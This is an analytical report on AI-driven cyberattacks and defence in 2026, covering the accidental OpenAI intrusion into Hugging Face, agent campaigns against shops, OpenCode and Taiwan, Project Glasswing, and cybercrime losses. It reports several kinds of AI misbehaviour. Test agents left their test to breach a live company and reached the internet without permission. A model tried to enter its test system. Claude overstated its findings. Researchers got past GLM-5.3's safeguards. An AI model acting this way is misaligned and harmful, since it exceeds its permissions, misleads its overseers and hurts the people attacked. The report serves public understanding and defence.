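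Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to do this was foreseeable, though the details were not. There were already test results on exploits and simulated networks, and AISI had recently described a hint of the behaviour itself, when a model that was accidentally given an impossible task tried to get into the system running the test. But none of these results gave forecasters a number for *q*.

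### A warning or a testing failure?

OpenAI called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) likewise warned that utilities, financial firms and hospitals would face greater risk as capable models became more widely available.

Others blamed OpenAI. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at Semgrep, objected to the story of an AI that went rogue, because people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. "Humans did that," he said (quoted in Muncaster, *OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's report supports part of this criticism. Staff had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission more than a month before the attack, and the company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

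Thomas is right about who was responsible, but that does not make the models any less capable. Recorded Future took roughly this position. It blamed poor governance more than a breakthrough in ability and thought most of the techniques were familiar, but it denied that the case was "merely a harmless laboratory accident". It was impressed that the agents had chosen and combined the steps themselves over several days.

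The case also adds to the laboratory evidence because the agents succeeded against a live, defended company. Epoch AI counted at least three previously unknown flaws that they used in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the intrusion showed that models could find new ways into real systems without reading the source code. Bengio and colleagues had questioned whether test results showed this. OpenAI's claim is probably right, although the agents did download some of Hugging Face's code during the intrusion.

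The intrusion is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do soon. The strongest model involved, a prototype, was never on sale, and OpenAI had let some agents reason at far greater length than its customers can. A member of the public using GPT-5.6 Sol would also have faced its normal safeguards. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones implies that an unrestricted equivalent of GPT-5.6 Sol would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. An equivalent of the prototype would presumably take longer. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag was hard to project for these models. It expected many more attacks at least as sophisticated if such abilities spread, or if AI systems kept taking offensive action on their own.

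### The European Commission's inquiries

Blame for a testing failure may also have legal consequences. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. By September, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, was examining both the Hugging Face case and a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

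In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of the enforcement powers over AI developers that the Commission had held since 2 August. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

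The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and these accidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the accidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over the stage of development when all the known accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened.

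## Attacks run by AI agents from August to October 2026

In three cases that became public between August and October 2026, attackers deliberately used AI agents against real targets. The earlier attack on Hugging Face was unintended. In the three deliberate cases, the agents broke into online shops, spent money from the accounts of a coding service's users, and stole personnel records from Taiwan's government. The campaign against the shops is the best documented, because a researcher watched it as it happened.

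### One hacker and 1,200 websites

According to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), a Chinese-speaking hacker began a campaign on 25 September, sending AI agents to attack shopping websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded with those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours.

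Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the campaign because the hacker had left a Cairn control panel open to anyone. Cairn is a free program for coordinating AI agents. In September another firm, Gambit Security, had described criminals who ran their agents with Cairn and other tools. Fagerland then searched for open Cairn panels, and from about 2 October he found more than 20 that criminals were probably using. The panels showed the targets, the instructions and what the agents had found so far.

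Fagerland (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, linked 14 of the panels, with a total of over 1,100 attack projects, to the campaign against shops. He sometimes called the attackers a group, so the "one hacker" in news coverage may be a simplification. He saw no obvious sign of a state behind any of the panels, but assumed that state hackers would know how to secure theirs.

Fagerland did not name the victims. Reuters identified them from the hacker's records and contacted them, so the evidence is more independent than for the 2025 cases, where nearly all of it came from Anthropic. Deere said it had responded to the breach and had seen no sign that anyone had reached sensitive data. SharkNinja said the agents got into only a separate site with product support information. Cummins was investigating a report about a site that an outside vendor ran for it. Two smaller businesses also said attackers had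 got in, and the other victims did not reply.

Only a few companies have confirmed anything. The total of more than 100 appears to come from the hacker's own records, in which the agents log their progress. Some of these recorded successes may not be real, since Claude often overstated its findings in the 2025 espionage campaign.

Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker's agents had taken. Fagerland thought the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems, to make money from it later. Similar attacks have ended in large thefts. Fagerland also found the panels of another hacker, who had stolen a large amount of credit card data, and the criminals in Gambit's September report had broken into 25 companies and taken at least 600,000 card records.

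Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly thirty years, thought the campaign proved that commercially available agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human help. Some of what the agents did impressed him. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main application, looked elsewhere and reported getting in after hours of trial and error. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters, using a term for unskilled hackers who use other people's tools.

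The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions on tactics. Someone had also chosen which countries and what kind of shop to attack, and had apparently automated giving the agents new targets. Cairn also lets its user add hints during an attack. The agents probably did nearly all of the breaking in, after a person had done some skilled work to prepare.

### What $50 per breach leaves out

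Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, apparently from a mixture of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. The widely quoted cost of $50 per breach follows from that:

- $5,000 ÷ 1,200 sites ≈ $4.20 per attempt
- 100 breaches ÷ 1,200 sites ≈ 8% success
- $4.20 ÷ 0.083 ≈ $50 per breach

The cost per attempt fits NorForge's estimate of about $5 per attack project, which Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reported. The cost per breach is more sensitive to errors in the records, and would rise to about $67 if a quarter of the recorded successes were false.

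Human labour would have cost far more. The sceptical blog post about Mythos Preview assumed that an expert charges $125 to $190 an hour, and at those rates $4.20 buys two minutes at most. Klein and Graham thought the 2025 espionage campaign would otherwise have needed a team of ten. A team that size could work about 1,200 hours in three weeks, or one hour per site. On the generous assumption that it matched the agents' success rate, each breach would cost $1,500 to $2,280, or 30 to 46 times as much as with the agents.

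Criminals may be able to hire people for much less. At $10 an hour, the same team would cost $120 per breach, only about two and a half times as much as the agents. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Fortune that agents work at a "fraction of the cost of human attackers". The calculation supports this, but the fraction depends heavily on how much the people they replace are paid.

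Criminals can also use ordinary software instead of people or agents. They have long used it to check huge numbers of websites for known flaws, at a cost per site far below $4. Agents are worth the extra money only where they find weaknesses that such software would miss. Fagerland's example suggests that they sometimes do, but the $50 figure does not show how many of the 100 sites a simple scanner could have breached for less.

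The figure covers only tokens, not servers or the time someone spent setting up the system. More importantly, it leaves out the work of turning access into money. A hacker with a way into a shop's website still has to collect card numbers, find buyers for them and hide the proceeds. The shop may notice the intrusion and shut the hacker out before any of this happens.

The risk of arrest could matter just as much. Suppose the hacker sees a 1% chance that the campaign will end in prison and would pay $500,000 to avoid prison. The risk is then equivalent to a $5,000 expense, as much as the tokens cost, and doubles the cost per breach to $100. Agents also lower the risk per breach, because the total risk probably grows more slowly than the number of victims. If the same hacker attacked ten sites by hand, the risk would be spread over one or two breaches at best.

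According to *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026), NorForge argued that such low costs make smaller online shops worth attacking for the first time. Simple scripts already catch badly defended firms, so "for the first time" goes too far, but the argument is right about firms that scripts cannot get into. If access to Marlow's website were worth $300 to a criminal, nobody would pay an expert $1,500 to get it. An agent that could do it for $50 would be worth using if other costs were less than $250. This hacker was not yet going after the smallest shops, though. A typical instruction described sites with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, presumably visits per month.

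### Stolen money at OpenCode

The attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, led directly to financial losses. On 18 October its founder, Dax Raad, wrote that an autonomous AI model had been "non-stop trying to attack our systems for the past 48 hours". *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the attackers got into some customers' accounts and spent those customers' money. OpenCode said this affected 1.4% of its users, and some reportedly lost as much as $1,700.

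These figures do not give total losses, but the maximum would be about $2.4 million per 100,000 users, if 1,400 accounts (1.4%) each lost $1,700. The real total was probably much lower, because $1,700 was the top of the range.

The evidence that AI ran the attack is weaker than in the campaign against shops, where Fagerland could read the agents' instructions and records. The public account of OpenCode's attacker comes from the company under attack. To a victim, an agent running around the clock can look much like conventional attack software or several people working in shifts. Raad may well be right, but the case adds little to what is known about how much agents can do without people.

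### The attack on Taiwan's government

The attack on Taiwan took place in July but became public on 12 August, when the Israeli security company Dream published an account of it. Dream said it had recovered the attackers' entire workspace, which SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes as an archive of roughly 1,400 files. From these files, Dream reconstructed a four-day operation in which up to eight agents worked at once. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reported that the agents had mapped 21 government systems, got into 85 user accounts and taken 2,500 personnel records.

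Dream did not name the country and refused to share its data with Reuters, but the Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers using AI agents had attacked government agencies in July. Its statement, covered in AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), is the closest thing to a first-hand account from the victim. It supports Dream's claim that the attack happened and involved agents, but does not confirm the company's figures. The ministry said the affected agencies had dealt with the attack and that it had begun issuing warnings on 20 July. SecureWorld dates the operation to early July, so the AI agents had probably finished before the warnings began.

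Accounts differ on how far the attackers got. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) says the operation had moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The Reuters story carried by AsiaOne says only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities. Scanning would be much less serious, since it is only a search for a way in and most organisations with a website face it constantly.

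Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. CNN reported that experts believed this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. But the ministry described a mixture of manual work and attacks assisted by AI agents. Cris Thomas, who had also objected to the story of a rogue AI at Hugging Face, told Reuters, "There's still a human in there somewhere." He meant that someone had chosen the targets and set the objective, which is compatible with agents carrying out the attack unaided. The ministry's description is harder to reconcile with full autonomy, and it comes from the body that investigated the attack.

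The attribution to China is uncertain. Dream named no group, and the ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. The main public evidence for a link to China is that the operation's internal communications were in simplified Chinese, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. Mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan does not, but people in Singapore and Malaysia use them too, and an attacker could easily use them to mislead investigators. China also has an obvious motive, and Taiwan has long accused it of hacking. The attackers probably spoke Chinese, but this evidence is not enough to tell whether they worked for the Chinese state.

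Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) went a little further and referred to "suspected People's Republic of China actors". Booz Allen is an American contractor that sells cyber services, and its report calls for more effort on AI attack and defence. The report gives the case one sentence, qualified with "reportedly", and offers no evidence of its own, so it should not count as a second source.

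### How these attacks compare with those of 2025

The table sets the new cases beside the two in which attackers used Claude in 2025.

| Case | Targets | Result | Known human role | Cost of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | unknown | at least 17 organisations affected | set goals and preferred methods | unknown |
| Espionage, 2025 | about 30 | a handful breached | chose targets, approved main steps, checked results | unknown |
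| Taiwan, July 2026 | several agencies | 85 accounts breached | some manual work | unknown |
| Online shops, September–October 2026 | over 1,200 | over 100 breached | chose targets, gave brief instructions | about $5,000 |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | one company | 1.4% of users affected | unknown | unknown |

The clearest change is in scale. The campaign against shops had about 40 times as many targets as the espionage campaign. If failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, about 55 attempts were running at any moment for three weeks. The shop campaign's success rate was 8%, lower than the espionage group's rate of about one in seven, but that group was attacking technology companies and governments. Getting into a shop's website is also a smaller achievement than moving through a whole network. At Marlow, getting into the website would be the first stage of the intrusion.

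Human involvement also seems to have fallen. Fagerland watched the agents work and concluded that they did not need supervision. The scale of the attacks is weaker evidence. In Anthropic's examples from the espionage campaign, the operator spent as little as two minutes on a phase of work. At two minutes per site, 1,200 sites would take 40 hours, which one person could easily manage in three weeks.

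Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker whose DeepSeek agent looked for targets and started attacks without human help. But the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work.

Costs are the hardest to compare because nobody has published what the attackers spent on AI in the other four cases. An estimate from one campaign is not enough to establish that the cost per breach is falling, although this is plausible.

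The NCSC forecast in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The campaign against shops is in one way a better test of this forecast than the Hugging Face intrusion, because the attacker was a criminal using tools that were already available, with no access to an unreleased model. Whether the campaign counts against the forecast depends on what "advanced" means. The agents seem to have completed many intrusions alone, some of them difficult, but most were against ordinary commercial websites.

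Attacks of this kind were spreading by the end of October, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on defending against Artex and similar programs that use AI agents to run attacks. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Google was seeing both state-linked groups and criminals adopt these programs.

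On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) attributes this to US officials. If the officials are right, agents have helped attackers get into networks much better defended than an online shop's, although a person may still have directed the important steps.

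## What AI has done for defenders

The abilities that let AI agents break into more than 100 companies in the autumn of 2026 can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Some defenders got these abilities early through Project Glasswing, a programme that has given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview since April. By November, AI was finding flaws much faster than people were repairing them. Companies fixing their own code had the most encouraging results.

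### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security. About 50 organisations were taking part by 22 May, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results. The programme later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

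In about a month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so Mozilla's record of fixing flaws may be unusually good.

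Much more is public about Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard showing how many flaws its models have found and what happened to them. The Cloud Security Alliance recorded the May figures for reports and fixes.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
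| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic's models found about 640 possible flaws a week, Anthropic reported about 150 a week, and developers fixed about 23. At that pace, developers would need almost four years to fix everything already reported. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates, are mistaken, or describe flaws that developers see no need to fix.

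Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average can only cover the flaws already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. The slower repairs were still unfinished, so the typical time must have been longer.

Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed that 94% are real. The models' severity ratings were less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed that 62% were that serious. Anthropic's April sample of 198 had suggested much closer agreement, with reviewers giving exactly the same rating 89% of the time.

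A flaw can also be real but not worth a developer's time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined reports to curl from OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Anthropic's findings straight to open-source projects. Of 34 published reports, curl's developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Nobody reviews these findings before they go out, and someone at curl had to read all the rejected ones. Most projects would probably reject fewer, because curl is unusually well tested.

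VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, called the programme's results "a staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that number. It is probably too low, because Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 and VulnCheck itself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Either way, developers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

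VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and argued that this undercuts the warnings about Mythos Preview. But a successful repair programme would also result in few exploited flaws, so the figure does little to show whether the warnings were overstated or the repairs worked.

Bruce Schneier complained in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but that reason has weakened with time. In November, the company acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline for publication, and gave the developers of the affected software another 30 days.

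### The five steps of a repair

Suppose the software behind Marlow's website has a flaw. Someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix and ship the fix to customers. Marlow is not protected until it installs the fix.

AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities more than any other part of the process. Confirming them is slower because it still depends largely on people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The company launched OSS Scanner partly for this reason, but the service shifts the confirmation work to the open-source projects. Anthropic's dashboard shows that 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had no outside review before going to projects.

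AI can also write fixes, as it did in DARPA's 2025 contest. In spring 2026, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This was faster than the open-source repairs, and Anthropic thought the main reason was that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Some of those volunteers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

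Some large companies now ship patches faster. One release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. But more patches could mean more work for Marlow, since someone has to check that each update does not break the order system. Installing an update can take more than a year, as Song's figure for hospitals shows.

The following invented numbers show what happens if finding becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes.

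| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 100 days | 10 days |
| Confirm it, write a fix and ship it | 30 days | 30 days |
| Install the fix | 70 days | 70 days |
| Total time until Marlow is protected | 200 days | 110 days |

Marlow is protected less than twice as fast. Even finding the flaw instantly would save only another ten days, because installing the fix now takes most of the time.

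Whether Marlow is safer also depends on the attacker. Suppose that, before the faster tool existed, an attacker would have found the same flaw after 150 days, leaving Marlow exposed for 50 days. If only the defenders get the tool, Marlow installs the fix 40 days before the attacker finds the flaw. If the attacker also searches ten times faster, they find the flaw on day 15 and Marlow is exposed for 95 days, almost twice as long as before.

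This example assumes that attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Potter and colleagues had suggested they might often find different ones, but Anthropic says that separate searches increasingly find the same flaw. Anthropic has therefore shortened the time developers get before it publishes a flaw (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). From January 2027 they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, 2026).

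Shorter deadlines may get fixes written sooner, but they don't make Marlow install them faster. Until a published fix reaches users, it can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is, so they may not need to find it themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users and turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

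### Do costs favour attackers?

*A Mythos moment?* (July 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argues that AI strengthens both attackers and defenders, but that their costs differ in a way that may favour attackers.

Part of the asymmetry arises because a software supplier has to pay to repair flaws as well as to find them. As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $9,000 to find and exploit a flaw, while the supplier spends $100,000 on security, including $20,000 to search for flaws. If AI makes finding and exploiting flaws 90% cheaper for both sides, the cost of the attack falls by 81%, to $1,900, but the supplier's costs fall by only 18%, to $82,000. If AI also halved the supplier's other costs, its total would fall to $42,000, so the result depends heavily on whether AI makes repairs cheaper too.

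According to the bulletin, the medium-term outcome depends on who has access to the best tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what economic incentives each side faces. Glasswing gave defenders better access for a while, and large companies can afford far more computing power than most criminals. Marlow has neither advantage and relies on its suppliers. They may have little incentive to make their software secure, because a supplier does not necessarily pay when a flaw in its program leads to a break-in at Marlow.

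The National Academies' June report also expected attackers to gain first, because AI reduces the time, skill and effort an attack takes, but it argued that defenders could gain more in the long run. The report's co-author Paul England, formerly of Microsoft Research, calls the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026). The hope is that AI will let defenders continuously search for flaws, patch them, watch for intruders and respond, which many now do only occasionally. Small security teams could then do work they now have no time for.

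This would require investment, cooperation between organisations and incentives that reward security. Another co-author, Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, warned that without such incentives, companies will keep putting new capabilities ahead of security. According to the report, restricting the most advanced models could give defenders time, but lasting security would depend more on building systems that can withstand attacks as the models spread.

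The two arguments are compatible, since one is mainly about the next few years and the other about what follows. The long-run case also requires defenders to fix flaws faster than programmers add them and better models find more. The growing number of rediscovered flaws is a mildly good sign, because if different searchers keep finding the same flaws, each fix is more likely to remove one that an attacker would have used. But a better model could still find flaws that all earlier searches missed.

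### How long the head start lasted

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start until attackers can get a similar one. The release of an open-weight model can end that head start abruptly.

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published that month by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The groups used different tests, so the higher October figure does not show that the gap grew.

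Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, had already argued in June that open-weight models made the debate about restricting Mythos Preview moot (Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). His conclusion was premature because the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was then about as good as Opus 4.6, which was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. When Z.ai announced it on 14 August, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to work on safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's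 comparison, GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, in *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to require safety tests for open-weight models, so its warning served its interests. But Anthropic was also conceding that a rival had matched a model it had called too dangerous to release. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment provides some independent evidence that GLM-5.3 can build serious exploits.

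It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at other kinds of hacking. Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put it level with the best models of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, a record for an open-weight model but still behind the leading models. An open-weight model has therefore probably matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but perhaps not at running a whole intrusion.

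The head start for exploits lasted less than five months from the April announcement, shorter than the six to twelve months Cheng and colleagues had expected. If developers worked at a steady pace over the summer, they had fixed roughly 400 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found in open-source software by the time anyone could download GLM-5.3. The partners had fixed many more in their own products, but Marlow was protected only if it had installed the updates.

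### The dispute over open-weight models

In late July 2026, Nvidia and other companies backed a letter urging governments not to restrict open-weight models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to sign it and that critics accused the company of trying to suppress its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or closed.

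Amodei also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do little good because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The main disagreement was over the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called the opposite "at least as likely" and said tests before release should settle the question.

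Amodei's example was biology, where an attacker might quickly make a virus that would take years to defend against. The comparison with software is imperfect because a company can sometimes write and ship a patch within days, but it is closer for organisations that take a year or more to install one. Tests before release can show only part of what Amodei wants to know, because they can measure how well a model builds exploits but not how quickly thousands of companies will install the fixes.

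The clearest argument for restrictions is that safeguards can fail. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Stronger safeguards might not have helped for long, since AISI notes that people who download a model can often remove them. Attackers can also use the model immediately, while defenders still have to confirm vulnerabilities, fix them and install the patches.

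During July's intrusion, Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open model, after a closed model refused to help, Forlini reported. Defenders often have to ask about malicious code and stolen passwords, and a filter may not be able to tell them from attackers. Running an open model on their own machines also keeps sensitive records away from an AI company. Supporters of open models can point to this case, which shows that safeguards can block defenders at a critical moment, but one case cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

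Closed-model developers can reduce this problem by approving security staff in advance. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). This should help companies with a security team, but Marlow probably would not have applied before an attack, and once it knew it needed access, applying might have taken too long.

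The programmer who writes as antirez argued in reply to Amodei that defenders need wide access to AI that finds flaws. Open models also usually appear only after similarly capable closed ones have been on sale for a while, and one person with access could leak a closed model anyway. Z.ai said its open model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). As with Glasswing, the benefit to users depends on how many of those flaws get fixed.

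By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked it to a serious attack. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly linked attack counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

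## Cybercrime losses and how much of them AI explains

Cybercrime losses have grown quickly for years. AI probably explains some of the recent growth, but nobody has measured how much. The best-known figures mainly cover scams rather than break-ins, and they come from victims, who rarely know what tools the criminal used.

### What the FBI's total counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime, mostly from Americans. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022.

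| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

In 2025 the number of complaints rose by about 17%, to just over a million, while the average loss per complaint rose by about 7%. Most of the increase in losses therefore came from the rise in complaints, which could mean more crime or more victims reporting it.

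Fraud made up 85% of the 2025 total. Fake investments cost victims $8.6 billion, mostly in cryptocurrency. Another $3 billion went to criminals who diverted payments by impersonating a company's staff or suppliers, or by taking over their email accounts.

The attacks described so far would mostly fall under what the FBI calls cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malware, networks of hijacked computers, and the theft of phone numbers. Together these cost victims $518 million in 2025, or 2.5% of the total. The figure was $666 million in 2023 and $414 million in 2024, so there is no clear upward trend. Some losses in other categories also began with a break-in, but even counting all email payment fraud and all personal data breaches raises the share to only 23%.

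The ransomware figure is especially low, at $32 million for 3,611 complaints. It normally leaves out lost business, staff time and the cost of outside help. If criminals encrypted Marlow's order system, and Marlow refused to pay, lost a week of sales and spent $200,000 on repairs, the FBI would normally record a loss of zero. For 2024, the FBI recorded $12 million in ransomware losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites a figure of $813 million for ransom payments worldwide that year, from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

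In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for about 70% of the AI-related losses. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, with no recorded losses, and the five cyber-threat categories together had about $6 million in AI-related losses. These figures depend on victims mentioning AI, and the FBI says that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Some victims may also blame AI wrongly, for example because a scam was unusually convincing.

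The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that Americans' true losses in 2025 were $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation probably got the $6.3 billion by scaling up the FBI's figure for such fraud, $893 million, in which case it isn't independent evidence about AI. The federation's total is 7.1 times the FBI's, and multiplying $893 million by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion. The same multiplication reproduces the federation's figure for cryptocurrency losses, so the federation seems to have scaled up every category equally, which leaves AI's share of losses at 4.3%, the same as in the FBI's data.

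### What cybercrime costs worldwide

The most careful recent estimate of global cybercrime damage is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) is the source of this estimate, and its three authors are researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The estimate includes fraud as well as hacking, but excludes stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security.

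| Part of the estimate | Amount per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money stolen from individuals | $200 billion | a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults |
| Losses and repair costs of businesses and public bodies | $200 billion | a 2025 British government survey of 2,180 businesses |
| Spending on prevention | $100 billion | market research on security spending |

Surveys of random samples avoid the main weakness of the FBI's data, because they also reach victims who never reported the crime. But getting from a survey to a global total takes several large steps. In the British survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome such as lost money or files, and the worst incident cost those businesses £8,260 on average. The calculation then runs as follows:

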